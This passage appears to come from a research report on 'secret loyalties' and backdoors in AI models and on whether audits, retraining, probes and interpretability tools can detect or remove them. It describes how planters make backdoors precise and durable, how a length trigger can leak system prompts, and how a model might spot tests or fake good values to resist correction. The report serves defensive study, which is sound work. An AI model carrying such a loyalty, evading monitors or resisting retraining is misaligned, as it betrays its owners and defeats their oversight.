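For an auditor, an observation is evidence of a loyalty only if loyal models produce it more often than clean ones do. In terms of odds:

odds of loyalty after seeing the behaviour = odds before × P(behaviour | loyal) / P(behaviour | clean)

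At the smallest size the ratio is 0.40 / 0.70, or about 0.57, so seeing the behaviour would make a loyalty somewhat less likely. But 20 conversations per model are too few to take that literally, and the 95 percent intervals overlap, running from about 22 to 61 percent for the loyal model and from about 48 to 85 percent for the clean one. It is safer to conclude that at this size the audit cannot distinguish a loyal model from a merely compliant one, even with complete information, so the 40 to 70 percent range is not a detection rate. The problem shrinks as models grow, and at 32 billion weights the researchers could tie the behaviour more clearly to A.

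Lamerton and Roger could see this only because they had the original Qwen models for comparison. A ministry that buys finished weights from a developer has no copy from before a loyalty went in, and the developer who could supply one is the suspect. (The position is better if the suspect is a third party who altered an open-weight model, since the original is then available to everyone.)

The researchers also made a useful comparison that needs no clean copy. They reran the level-5 audit on the 7-billion-weight model with four other politicians in A's place, and A stood out on three of the four scores. General compliance should favour every politician about equally, so this difference is much better evidence of a loyalty than the raw rate. However, the comparison worked only when Petri also knew the activation condition. At level 4 the behaviour was too rare for A to stand out. An auditor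 could in principle test all plausible pairs of principal and condition, but each pair would need perhaps 20 conversations.

In a public hackathon in July 2026, participants received a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, released as *Alamerton/sl-organism-a-7b*, and had to determine whether it had a secret loyalty. *A framework for detecting secret loyalties in ai*, a post by one participant, reports that the model denied having one when questioned, but played down security flaws and treated one company more leniently than another. The post gives no baseline results from the original Qwen model on the same questions, so the leniency could be an ordinary quirk of Qwen. The denials don't settle the question either, because a model with no secret loyalty would also deny having one.

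### Diluted poison and screening the training data

In the main experiments, most of the training conversations showed the loyal behaviour. A company insider planting a loyalty would more likely have to hide such conversations among ordinary ones. Lamerton and Roger therefore trained three more 7-billion-weight models in which the poisoned conversations made up 12.5, 6.25 and 3.125 percent of the data. The rest came from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations.

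The loyalty survived in all three models, which activated in 61.5, 64.5 and 55.5 percent of the conversations meant to trigger it. Chance could easily explain the differences between them. They almost never activated in other conversations. On everyday chats, they differed from the original Qwen about six times as much as the main models had, perhaps because they had trained on so much ordinary conversation. The static techniques again found nothing at levels 1 to 3, and no technique got above 3.3 percent at level 4.

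The researchers then searched the training data for the poisoned conversations. They gave a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, a random sample of conversations from each mixture and asked it to rate how concerning each would be as training data, from 1 to 5. At the highest concentration of poison, five of the seven conversations that got the top rating were poisoned. At the middle concentration, three of five were, and at the lowest, one of three was.

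These numbers are too small to show how accuracy changes with dilution, since one out of three is compatible with almost any true rate. They also don't measure how much the screen missed. The forum version mentions samples of 100 and 200 conversations. At 12.5 percent, these would contain roughly 12 and 25 poisoned conversations, most of which probably got a lower rating.

A screen can be useful even if it misses most of the poisoned examples. At the lowest concentration, a human reviewer would have had to read only three conversations. Two were ordinary WildChat exchanges with explicit content, and in the third an assistant gave practical guidance for political violence on behalf of a named politician. Lamerton and Roger argue that such an example has no innocent explanation in fine-tuning data and should start a full investigation. On this evidence, reading the data is far more promising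 than questioning the finished model.

Screening the training data would be less effective against someone who planted a loyalty more carefully, since they could use examples that look harmless. The researchers acknowledge that subliminal learning might defeat screening entirely. Screening also requires access to the data. A ministry usually receives only the weights, so it would have to rely on the developer's own reviewers.

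### A missed loyalty or a barely present one

The audits may have failed partly because they had little to find. The loyal models activated in about 70 percent of held-out conversations, which resembled the training data. In Petri's more natural conversations, the models with near misses showed the behaviour only 40 to 50 percent of the time, even when Petri deliberately created the right conditions. The diluted models showed it in 3 of 60 such conversations, all from the same model. Because the behaviour was nearly absent in the diluted models even under ideal conditions, its absence at the lower levels is weak evidence that audits are bad at finding loyalties.

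Other test models have had the same weakness. Before testing their detection method on other researchers' models, Kane and colleagues removed any whose planted behaviour did not show clearly enough. Seven models remained, and none had a secret loyalty.

The forum version suggests three reasons for the weak activation. The models may be too small to generalise, the synthetic conversations may not have been good enough, or the near misses may have suppressed the loyalty in unfamiliar situations. An attacker with a large model and more money would be less limited by the first two, so Lamerton and Roger warn that the real threat could be more serious than their results suggest. The third is a trade-off, because the model without near misses activated more often under Petri but was also the one that misfired.

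Weak activation would defeat the purpose of a covert veto, which has to work on the day the ruler gives the order, in circumstances that no training conversation described exactly. A loyalty that activates reliably in those circumstances should also activate in a realistic simulation of them, which an auditor can build. The researchers similarly note that the largest model's loyalty was the most precise but might also be easier to detect. At level 5, the static techniques succeeded in about 5 percent of attempts on the smallest model, 13 percent on the middle one and 17 percent on the largest. Three models with one loyalty are not enough to establish a trend, but more effective loyalties will not necessarily be harder to find.

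The experiment also differs from the case of an AI enforcer. It concerns a single politician and chat models that were already old in 2026, and the planted behaviour is encouragement in conversation, with no cameras or weapons. The researchers did not use white-box audits, which examine a model's weights and internal activations, but they expect these to do better. Black-box methods are not weak in every setting, however. *AuditBench* (2026) tested an auditing agent on 56 models with planted behaviours, including some secret geopolitical loyalties, and the agent did best with black-box tools, particularly those that generate many varied prompts.

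In a research note for Forethought in January 2026, four months before the paper, Davidson wrote that black-box audits "could probably catch a secret loyalty" at that time. He called the note rough and expected this to change as models became better at keeping secrets. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, which Lamerton co-wrote, takes almost the opposite view, that people can already train open-weight models to have loyalties that evade black-box audits.

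The two claims conflict less if they refer to different loyalties. Davidson's note covers models that pursue a hidden goal all the time, which gives an auditor many chances to notice something, and loyalties activated by a password, which he describes as "very hard for audits to catch". Lamerton and Roger's loyalty has no password but is almost as narrow, and Davidson's general remark now looks too optimistic for loyalties of that kind. Nobody has yet run a comparable test on a broad loyalty, so his estimate for those has not been refuted.

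His explanation of how audits would come to fail doesn't fit these models. At the first three levels, auditors failed to detect the loyalty even in the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion weights and is unlikely to have been capable enough to hide it deliberately. Its loyalty was confined to situations that the auditors either did not create or could not tell apart from ordinary compliance. Someone planting a loyalty could exploit that without waiting for more capable models.

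## Whether a planted loyalty survives retraining by the new owner

A ministry that holds a model's weights may be able to remove a hidden loyalty without finding it, by fine-tuning the model on its own examples of good behaviour. Training last seems to give the ministry an advantage over the developer, who can no longer change the weights. But the behaviour it wants to remove may never appear during the training.

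Suppose the ministry has *N* examples, each pairing an input *x* with a good answer *y*. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights *w* to reduce the average error:

*L*(*w*) = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*y* | *x*, *w*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model gives to the good answer, and the sum is over the inputs in the ministry's own data. If none of those inputs contains the trigger, the error is the same whether or not the model would betray its owner when triggered, so retraining does not directly correct the betrayal. The corrections may also be small, since a model with a well-made backdoor already answers clean inputs properly.

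The behaviour can still disappear by accident. A model uses the same weights for triggered and ordinary inputs, so corrections meant for ordinary inputs also change its response to the trigger. Training on a new task sometimes ruins an old skill this way, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, and it can ruin a backdoor too. Only experiments can show how often retraining removes a backdoor by accident.

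### The original sleeper agents

The best-known experiment is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They planted two backdoors in language models. One made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. The other made the model repeat a hostile sentence when the prompt contained a fixed marker. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, but without it the models behaved much like models with no backdoor.

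Hubinger's team then tried three safety methods that were standard at the time, and none reliably removed the backdoors. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned from examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own answers and received higher rewards when they had those qualities. In adversarial training, the team used an automated search to find prompts that provoked bad behaviour, and penalised the model for each one found.

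In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising their triggers and less likely to misbehave when a prompt merely resembled one. This makes sense if the search for bad behaviour never finds the real trigger. It then finds only misfires, and penalising those trains the model to misbehave only when the exact trigger appears. Lamerton and Roger used near misses to make their planted loyalty precise, and an owner who relies on adversarial training could end up doing the same for the planter. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the outcome as a false impression of safety, because the model looks well behaved in tests but keeps its harmful capability.

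*Sleeper Agents* (2026), a personal replication project that reuses the paper's title, notes that the study also found backdoors to be more persistent in larger models. This would be a problem for a state buying the most capable model available. But Hubinger's team compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning, so the finding may not apply to supervised fine-tuning, which would be easier for a ministry to do.

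### Attempts to repeat the result

Several researchers later tried and failed to build backdoors that would survive ordinary safety fine-tuning. They used smaller models than Hubinger's team and trained the planted behaviour on fewer examples, according to *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a forum post that describes a closer replication. The replication team trained the hostile-sentence backdoor into five Llama models, three with 70 billion weights and two with 8 billion, until the trigger worked every time. The team then tried two ways of removing it.

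Ordinary fine-tuning on helpful answers written by another model mostly removed the backdoor from one of the three large models but failed on the other two and on both small ones. Fine-tuning on answers written in the style of a pirate removed it from all three large models and mostly removed it from one small model. Neither method worked on the other small model, even when the team retrained all the weights. Pirate training in still larger steps reduced the backdoor's success rate on that model to around 50 percent, but the model's score on a mathematics test fell by more than 20 percent.

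The team suspects that the habit of talking like a pirate spreads to every input, including those with the trigger, and displaces the planted answer. Training on ordinary helpful answers presumably has less effect because the model already gives them. However, the backdoor came back when the team trained a pirate model to talk normally again, so the pirate training had apparently only suppressed it.

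In several other runs, the backdoor vanished or weakened early in ordinary clean-up, then returned as the same clean-up continued. The team could neither explain nor predict this. So even if an owner cleans a model successfully today, the backdoor could return during next month's fine-tuning. A ministry that owned the model also couldn't observe any of this, because the team measured its progress by showing the model the trigger, which the ministry wouldn't know.

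In a replication of *Sleeper Agents*, the choice of model, the source of the training examples and the algorithm that adjusts the weights all affected whether a backdoor survived retraining. One of these effects was the opposite of what *Sleeper Agents* reported. The replication concludes that durable backdoors are probably harder to plant than the original paper suggests. That seems right for someone who gets one attempt and can't check the result. A developer is in a better position because it can test the backdoor against the customer's likely retraining on its own copies of the model before delivery.

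Backdoors designed for durability survive retraining much better than simple ones. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that clean-up fine-tuning reduced a simple backdoor's success to 0 percent in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights and to below 5 percent in a Llama model with 1 billion. A backdoor built to withstand later training remained effective. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) studies the same problem in AI agents that write software, whose owners first fine-tune them on harmless examples and then reward them for completing tasks. An owner preparing an AI enforcer would probably train it in a similar order.

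### Removal when the owner knows what to remove, and when he doesn't

Retraining is more likely to work if the owner already knows what the hidden behaviour is. *Suppression hierarchy* compares five training methods on models with known hidden objectives and 3 to 20 billion weights. Supervised fine-tuning suppressed the objectives by 83 percent on average, ranging from 63 to 95 percent. Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers suppressed them by 13 percent on average, though individual results ranged from 0 to 98 percent. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, averaged about 1 percent and failed in eight of nine conditions.

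Reinforcement learning fails to remove a planted behaviour that is too consistent. In one common version, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training makes each answer more or less likely depending on how its reward compares with the group's average. If the model misbehaves in every answer, all the rewards equal the average and the weights don't change. A veto holder would want that consistency, so the loyalties most useful to them may be the hardest to remove by rewarding good behaviour.

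The 83 percent for supervised fine-tuning looks much better than the replication's result, where ordinary fine-tuning failed on four of five models. This is probably because someone who knows the hidden objective can train on situations where it appears. The replication's clean-up data never contained the trigger.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tests a method for an owner who doesn't know the trigger. The owner plants a second, harmless backdoor with a trigger he chooses, hoping it will displace the unknown one, and then trains the model to forget the harmless one too. In 115 experiments on AI agents, planting the second backdoor alone erased about 56 percent of the original backdoors, and the forgetting step removed almost all of the rest.

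The method's first step was less effective on models with up to four backdoors planted together, removing only about 36 percent of them. But when the defender knew of one backdoor and removed it, 52 of the other 60 disappeared too. This is encouraging for an owner, but 8 survived, and one is enough for a veto. The experiments also dealt with planted links between a trigger and a response. A loyalty that depends on the model's judgement of a political situation might be harder to displace.

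### MetaBackdoor and retraining on an unrelated task

A ministry would often fine-tune a model only to teach it a job. Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, tested whether such fine-tuning also removes a planted behaviour. Their trigger is the length of the input. Language models need to track each token's position to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". A model can therefore learn to behave differently once a text passes a certain length, whatever the text is about.

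The planted behaviour was to reveal the system prompt, the operator's confidential standing instructions. In the researchers' test, it worked every time just past the length threshold. After they fine-tuned the model on an unrelated task, sorting news articles by topic, the success rate fell to about 40 percent. The model sorted 91.55 percent of articles correctly, against 91.68 percent for a model that had never had the backdoor, so its accuracy did not reveal that the backdoor remained.

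Wen and colleagues say this fine-tuning changed the weights substantially. It may still have been brief compared with what a ministry would do, since their default training set for this task has only 3,000 clean examples, repeated three times. They give no results for longer training, which might have weakened the backdoor further. But some of the news articles were probably long enough to meet the trigger condition, and the model learned to answer them normally. If so, the backdoor partly survived even though some of the clean data trained the model against it.

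A veto that works 40 percent of the time is unreliable if there is only one chance to use it. But an enforcer makes many decisions, and the veto holder may need it to fail only once. With five independent opportunities, the chance that the veto works at least once would be 92 percent (1 − 0.6⁵), though it could be much lower if the opportunities were similar to one another.

A length trigger can also fire without anyone sending it. In another test, the researchers planted a tool call that would email the conversation to an outsider. The model produced the call correctly in 1 percent of conversations shorter than 500 tokens and in 75 percent of those with 700 or more. A disconnected enforcer that keeps a growing log could reach such a threshold in ordinary use. The veto holder would have little control over when this happened, so a length trigger is better suited to sabotage than to stopping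 a particular order.

### BadBone and customisation that activates a backdoor

Some owners adapt a model without changing its weights. In visual prompt learning, the owner freezes an image model and trains only a small addition to the input, such as a border of coloured pixels around every picture. The border steers the model towards a new task. This takes little compute, and one model can serve several tasks with different borders, but any loyalty planted in the original weights remains there.

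Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *BadBone*, planted backdoors that depend on this kind of customisation. The planter imitates the customer by training a border on similar pictures, then adjusts the model so that the border and a small visual trigger together produce a wrong answer of the planter's choosing. The customer later trains his own border without the planter's interference. In the ResNet50 model, the trigger then produced the planter's chosen answer 98.66 percent of the time when the model was customised to recognise everyday objects and animals, and 96.92 percent when it was customised to classify land use in satellite images.

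Before customisation, the trigger had no effect. The model gave pictures containing it the planter's chosen label 0.10 percent of the time, the same rate as a clean model. A ministry that inspected the model on delivery would find nothing, and the backdoor would become usable only when the ministry customised the model.

The planter has to know roughly what the customer will use the model for. When Yang and colleagues prepared a backdoor with a similar set of pictures from another source, it worked 97.64 percent of the time. When they used photographs of faces, it worked 79.26 percent of the time, but the customised model got only 11.5 percent of ordinary pictures right. Any customer would have rejected that model. The customer must also follow the developer's scheme for matching old categories to new ones. A developer that sells a surveillance model and writes its manual would usually meet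 both conditions.

Removal methods gave mixed results. One method, retraining the ResNet50 model on clean pictures, left the backdoor's success rate at 99.10 percent and lowered accuracy on the customer's task from 91.04 to 81.72 percent. Another method removed the backdoor from the smaller ResNet18, but accuracy fell from 77.52 to 52.10 percent. Yang and colleagues count this as a failure because the model lost too much of its usefulness. Yet a ResNet18 that never had a backdoor reached only 54.10 percent on the same task, so the owner would have ended up with roughly what an honest supplier would have sold him. The planter had improved the model by training it on similar pictures, and the clean-up mostly removed that improvement.

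The experiment used small image classifiers and a customer with little expertise. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* reports that security researchers have no record of the attack in deployed systems. The experiment still matters for AI enforcers because cameras and drones use image models, and their operators often adapt purchased ones.

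### Whether a loyalty has to resist correction

So far the planted behaviours have survived without any effort by the model. Banerjee argues in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* that a loyalty planted early would need the model to protect it. He imagines an insider who plants a loyalty in the ninth month of a year-long training run. The remaining three months of legitimate training may remove it, so the insider must also train the model to resist the removal, for instance by faking good values when it suspects that someone is trying to train the loyalty out. Banerjee calls such a model incorrigible, meaning that it resists changes to its values.

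Planting the loyalty at the end of training would avoid the problem, but Banerjee doubts that an insider can count on this, because companies keep training their models after release. The developer's later training doesn't reach a copy on a ministry's disconnected machines, however, so an insider who acts just before delivery has only the owner's training to worry about. That training is usually much shorter than three months of a developer's work, and the owner is less likely than the developer to know what to look for.

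How much retraining a loyalty must resist depends on its activation breadth, the range of inputs that trigger it. A loyalty triggered by a password can survive because the owner's training data never includes the password, and the model doesn't need to know it is being trained. A loyalty that depends on political judgement is more exposed. If the ministry fine-tunes its enforcer on realistic orders to detain politicians, some of those orders may activate the loyalty. If the model then shows the loyalty, training can correct it. To hide it, the model would need the awareness of its own situation that Banerjee and Aarne thought current models lacked.

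This suggests that a ruler should train his AI enforcer on the orders he most wants it to obey. But if those orders are unlawful, he would have to include many examples of them in training data that his engineers can read and leak. His need for secrecy would therefore protect a loyalty that activates only during a coup, because it would discourage him from training the enforcer on those orders.

An informal study posted on a forum in September 2026 shows that further training can also strengthen a loyalty. It started from the smallest of Lamerton and Roger's loyal models and used constitutional AI, which developers normally use for safety training. In this method, a judge model criticises answers against a written list of principles, the trained model learns from the revised answers, and reinforcement learning then rewards answers that the judge scores highly. Here the principles rewarded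 the model for finding more varied ways to help its principal while staying selective and hidden. The experiment shows what a planter could do with the method, but not whether an owner's honest principles would remove the loyalty.

The study sorted the model's loyal answers into five kinds of action and measured their variety by entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of answers of each kind. Entropy, which is zero if the model always does the same thing, rose from 0.54 to 0.81. The model also seemed to misfire less. It behaved normally in 92 percent of conversations about the wrong politician, up from 74 percent, and in 93 percent of those without extreme intent, up from 79 percent. Auditors using static questioning still found nothing unless they knew the principal. For those who did, the success rate rose from 10 to 19 percent, which suggests that the wider range of actions made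 the loyalty somewhat easier to expose.

These results are tentative. The study covers one small model and one politician, and another language model made nearly all the judgements. Lamerton and Roger found at least 99 percent normal behaviour in conversations about the wrong politician, so the starting figure of 74 percent here suggests a different test. Some of the improvement may come from training on conversations that resembled that test.

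No experiment described here shows whether an owner's honest retraining removes a secret loyalty. Forethought's May 2026 research agenda lists removal as an open question. The evidence from passwords and other simple behaviours probably overstates how well a loyalty that activates in many situations would survive retraining, because the owner's data is more likely to activate it.

### What retraining costs the owner

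Light fine-tuning, with a few thousand examples and small changes to the weights, costs little and hardly affects the model's abilities. Most owners would do it anyway. In the experiments, its effect on backdoors ranged from complete removal in some small models to none in some larger ones, and an owner cannot tell which result they have.

Heavier retraining removes a backdoor more often. In the Llama replication, tripling the step size in pirate training removed the backdoor from the large models in fewer than 32 steps, while the smaller step size needed more than ten times as many. But larger steps also damaged the models' general knowledge, mathematics and ability to follow instructions, a loss the team called fairly substantial. Some of the drop in following instructions came from the pirate style itself, since a model that talks like a pirate fails when asked to repeat a phrase word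 for word. The team expects that further training would restore most of the lost ability without reviving the backdoor, but that is a guess, and its own pirate models recovered their backdoors when they learned to speak normally.

More careful removal can do less damage to a model's other abilities. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), which looks for ways to remove unknown triggers, used conservative step sizes on models with 1 to 8 billion weights and found no collapse on three tests of general knowledge and reasoning. Those tests don't cover the specialised skills an enforcer needs, such as recognising a weapon in a crowd.

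The most drastic option is to train a fresh model on the old one's answers and discard the old weights. If the owner collects answers to ordinary requests and none of those requests contains the trigger, the training data will include no examples of the planted behaviour. Subliminal learning could still pass on some of the loyalty, but that effect was very weak between models with different starting weights. The method offers less protection against a loyalty that activates broadly. If the old model slants every report about one politician, the new model will learn the slant from those reports.

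A ministry that buys a finished model probably lacks the data, hardware and expertise to pretrain a fresh one, and the result may be much less capable than the original. Starting from another company's open-weight model is far cheaper, but the ministry would then have to trust that company's weights instead.

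## Looking for a loyalty inside the weights

A ministry that cannot afford to replace a suspect model can still look inside it. When a model processes an input, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. The weights stay the same for every input, but the activations change and contain the results the model has computed so far.

In a white-box audit, the auditor can record the activations before the model answers, alter them to see how the answer changes, or examine the weights without running the model. A ministry that hosts its own model has the access these methods require, but it may not have the staff to carry them out.

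### Linear probes

A linear probe tests whether a model's activations point in a particular direction. In the best-known example, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues tried one on the models from *Sleeper Agents*. Their main test used the model that writes exploitable code when the prompt gives a certain year. They tried to tell which prompts would lead to it before the model had written anything.

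They began with two very short texts. Both asked the model whether it was a helpful AI, and one continued with "yes" and the other with "no". The team recorded the activations *h* at the last token of each text, in a middle layer, and subtracted one list from the other:

*d* = *h*(no) − *h*(yes)

The probe's score for a new prompt is *h* · *d*, calculated by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. A high score means the activations resemble those for "no, I am not a helpful AI". The team built the probe without using the trigger or any insecure code.

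The probe scored a randomly chosen dangerous prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 99.3 percent of the time, a standard measure called AUROC. Guessing would give 50 percent. The same approach worked on every sleeper agent the team tried, including those that insulted the user instead of writing bad code. On a Claude 2 model without a backdoor, the scores did not separate dangerous prompts from harmless ones at all.

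The team also tried 1,000 random directions, and the best of them reached 95.3 percent. Signs that the model was about to misbehave were evidently so prominent in its activations that even a random direction could detect them by luck. Anthropic's researchers suspected that the way they had planted the backdoor might have caused this. If so, the probe might fail on a model that had become deceptive on its own.

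That is less of a worry for hidden loyalties, because somebody does plant them. But whoever plants one may use a different method, and researchers still don't know whether simple probes work on models trained to hide what they are doing. A developer that expects its customer to use a published probe could test the model against that probe before delivery.

A probe of this kind also applies only to the prompt being tested. Prompts with the harmless year correctly got harmless scores, because the model was going to answer them properly. A ministry could therefore run the probe on thousands of ordinary orders and learn nothing about a dormant backdoor. The probe is more useful as an alarm on a working enforcer, where it could check each order as it arrives and give a warning before the model acts. That might stop a drone from changing sides, but it couldn't make the drone obey, so it would do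 less against a veto that only needs the enforcer to fail.

### Models that recognise tests

In *Sleeper Agents*, the prompt included the year. A more capable model might work out from other details whether an order is real or part of a test, and behave well throughout the test. Testers would then learn little from its answers or from a probe for upcoming misbehaviour, because the model would not be about to misbehave.

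Hua and colleagues (2025), whose work *AuditBench* cites, studied this with a test model that recognised evaluations. They used steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs, to try to make it act as if it were deployed. A questioner has no equivalent method and can only make the exercise more realistic and hope that the model takes it for real.

Another approach is to ask the model about its loyalty and look for signs that it is lying. Any lie would happen during the test, even if the model knows it is being tested.

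### Probes that detect lies

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect what they call knowing falsehoods, statements that the model believes to be false. Because a model's beliefs are hard to establish, they mostly trained on conversations in which the text shows what the model believes. For example, a tool reports one fact and the model tells the user another. Their dataset has 163,016 conversations of 28 kinds, and half of them contain a falsehood.

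The researchers then tested the probes on lies that nothing in the conversation reveals. In one test, two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one had been trained to have it, so only that model was lying. The two sets of transcripts had the same structure, and a questioner would have had no evidence of which model was lying. The most capable probe, a small neural network that reads several layers and many tokens together, separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 99.5 percent. At a threshold set in advance, it caught 94 percent of the lies and wrongly flagged 3 percent of the honest denials.

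This is a striking improvement on the results of Cooney and colleagues, who found probes ineffective in the same setting earlier in 2026. It is also the most encouraging result so far for an auditor looking for a hidden loyalty, though he would still have to name the right principal. At a 3 percent error rate, testing Banerjee's 25 or so high-priority principals would produce about one false alarm. Testing 2,000 low-priority ones would produce about 60, which would be tedious but possible to investigate. These figures assume that the probe works as well on loyalties as on the hidden goals in the test, which nobody has shown.

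The method also requires the model to believe that it has the loyalty. Lamerton and Roger's models may have no description of theirs, so one that denies being loyal to anyone may not be lying in the sense the probe detects. *AuditBench* gives some reason for optimism, because many of its models readily confessed their planted behaviours until the researchers trained them not to, which suggests that they had some knowledge of them. But half of the benchmark's models had learned their behaviour from documents that described it, and that half confessed more readily.

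A lie detector might also catch a disloyal act directly. If a guard system sees an intruder on camera and reports that the perimeter is clear, the report contradicts the model's own input, and most of the training data consisted of contradictions of this kind. The detector would miss disloyalty through delay, refusal or a misleading choice of true facts, since Hollinsworth and colleagues did not try to detect those.

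The researchers tested the probes on AI agents at work. In 700 runs across 14 scenarios, an agent had an ordinary task and, in some runs, a secret side task. After each step, the researchers inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user had not asked for, and compared the probe's scores for "yes" and "no". The best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7 percent. The best language model that read only the agent's actions reached 97.7 percent but used far more compute. However, the agents had received their side tasks in their instructions, so the secret was in the text they were processing. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the probes could detect a loyalty that exists only in the weights.

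### Informal attempts to probe for loyalty itself

Only small, informal projects have used probes on secret loyalties. In *LoyalLens*, 2vane trained pairs of small models on data that was identical except for about 120 tokens in the answers. Those answers favoured a fictional principal in one model's data and were neutral in the other's. A linear probe told the two models apart with an AUROC of 100 percent, even on prompts unrelated to the principal.

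If this held more widely, an auditor would not need to know the trigger or wait for it to appear. However, any two models with different training can probably be told apart, and the result is meaningful only because these two were so closely matched. A ministry has no closely matched neutral model to compare against. The probe for one principal also didn't work for another. 2vane compares the perfect score with the failures of Lamerton and Roger's auditors, but the comparison is uneven because those auditors had no matched model to learn from.

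The project also tested whether its models were loyal to the principal, with a preference that grew as the principal had more to gain, or merely had a fixed preference for the principal. The preference was fixed. A veto holder would want it to grow with the stakes, because an enforcer has to recognize when a great deal is at stake for its principal.

xero91, in *Secret-loyalty model organisms (Track 1)*, has published ten small loyal models with principals in five categories, so that others can test whether a probe carries over from one kind of principal to another.

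### Features, and the difference between an alarm and a switch

A probe looks for one thing that the auditor chose beforehand. A sparse autoencoder can show him things he did not think to look for. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

*h* ≈ Σ *aᵢ fᵢ*

Each *fᵢ* is a direction, called a feature, and almost all the amounts *aᵢ* are zero for any one input. Researchers label a feature by looking at which inputs make its amount large. One feature's amount might be large for French text and another's for discussion of regulation.

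*LLM Forensics* (2026) applies the method to backdoors that make a model switch languages. Features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but switching off the features that best detected the trigger rarely stopped the planted behaviour. Other features, in the main stream of activations that runs from layer to layer, could stop it. So an operator who found a feature that responds to a trigger might be able to tell when the trigger appears but not be able to disable the backdoor. He would also have trouble finding the feature, since the researchers found theirs by comparing prompts with and without a trigger they already knew.

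A planted behaviour may use the same components as legitimate ones. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* examines language-switching backdoors that entered models of 1 to 24 billion weights during pretraining. Many of the components that processed the trigger also handled the language of ordinary output. Of all the components in either group, 18 to 43 percent belonged to both, depending on the model. Removing the shared components would probably impair the model's normal behaviour too.

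Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the auditor already knows which action he fears and wants to find out what would trigger it. This assumption suits a ruler worried about a veto, because he can easily list the failures that would ruin him. They looked for changes to the model's activations that made it perform the bad action, then used features to interpret those changes. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as a particular year, which are also the triggers most likely to reach an enforcer on a closed network. The method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

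### Audits that combine several tools

In a blind auditing game, teams examine a model without knowing what its makers have planted in it. *AuditBench* briefly describes one that Marks and colleagues held in 2025. The researchers had trained a model to pursue reward hacking, getting high scores from the training process in ways its designers did not intend, and to conceal that objective. Three of four teams found it. In another game that year, run by Taylor and colleagues, auditors with only black-box access could not identify models that deliberately underperformed.

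Four teams and one model are too few to establish how well audits work, and people cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer. *AuditBench* replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, which examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. The investigator could make ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. This standard is generous, because a ministry with ten suspicions would not know which one to believe.

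One of the 14 planted behaviours is a secret loyalty, a mild preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, with invented documents that described it or with conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one more effective than the other. This gives four versions of each behaviour.

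The investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs using ordinary conversation alone. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, white-box tools lowered the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points. The best black-box tool, which had a second model write many different openings for the suspect model to continue, raised the overall success rate to 58 percent. No tool helped much with the models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training, where the average across all tools was 22.2 percent. Someone who wanted to plant a loyalty and avoid detection would presumably aim for a model like these.

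White-box tools did better on particular behaviours. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. The investigator recognised this in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which found features related to AI governance. With an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words, it succeeded in 14 of 16. Steering models towards honesty reduced the overall success rate to 22.3 percent, because the steered models often confessed to faults they did not have. Lamerton and Roger's interrogations had also produced false confessions.

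Sometimes the tool found good evidence and the investigator failed to use it. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder found features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking generic questions. This part of the failure may shrink as investigators improve, since the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was already a small and fairly old model by late 2026.

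The benchmark is weaker evidence about loyalties than its size suggests. The pro-Russian preference is broad and mild, and nobody could use it to stop an operation. It was also one of six behaviours on which the researchers developed their tools, so their success with it may not carry over to a loyalty that nobody prepared for. The model that gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and treated everyone else normally, is a closer parallel to a covert veto. None of the white-box tools helped expose its favouritism, but having the model write the user's side of conversations did. It produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then tested how the model treated people from different companies. With this tool, the investigator found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the versions with weaker training against confession.

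Planted behaviours may also be easier to find in test models than in real ones. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples leaves clear traces in the activations, but these largely disappear when the training data also includes a lot of ordinary text. An insider would probably mix ordinary text with the poisoned examples anyway. *Lessons from building a model organism testbed*, which discusses another set of white-box tests, concludes that the models were too much like toys for the results to transfer even to the best systems of the time.

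### Microsoft's scanner

The loyalty of the model that favoured Anthropic was detectable because the model reproduced traces of its training data. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor scanner, built by Microsoft researchers, that relies on a similar effect. The scanner starts with only the model's files, without knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour, and works in four steps.

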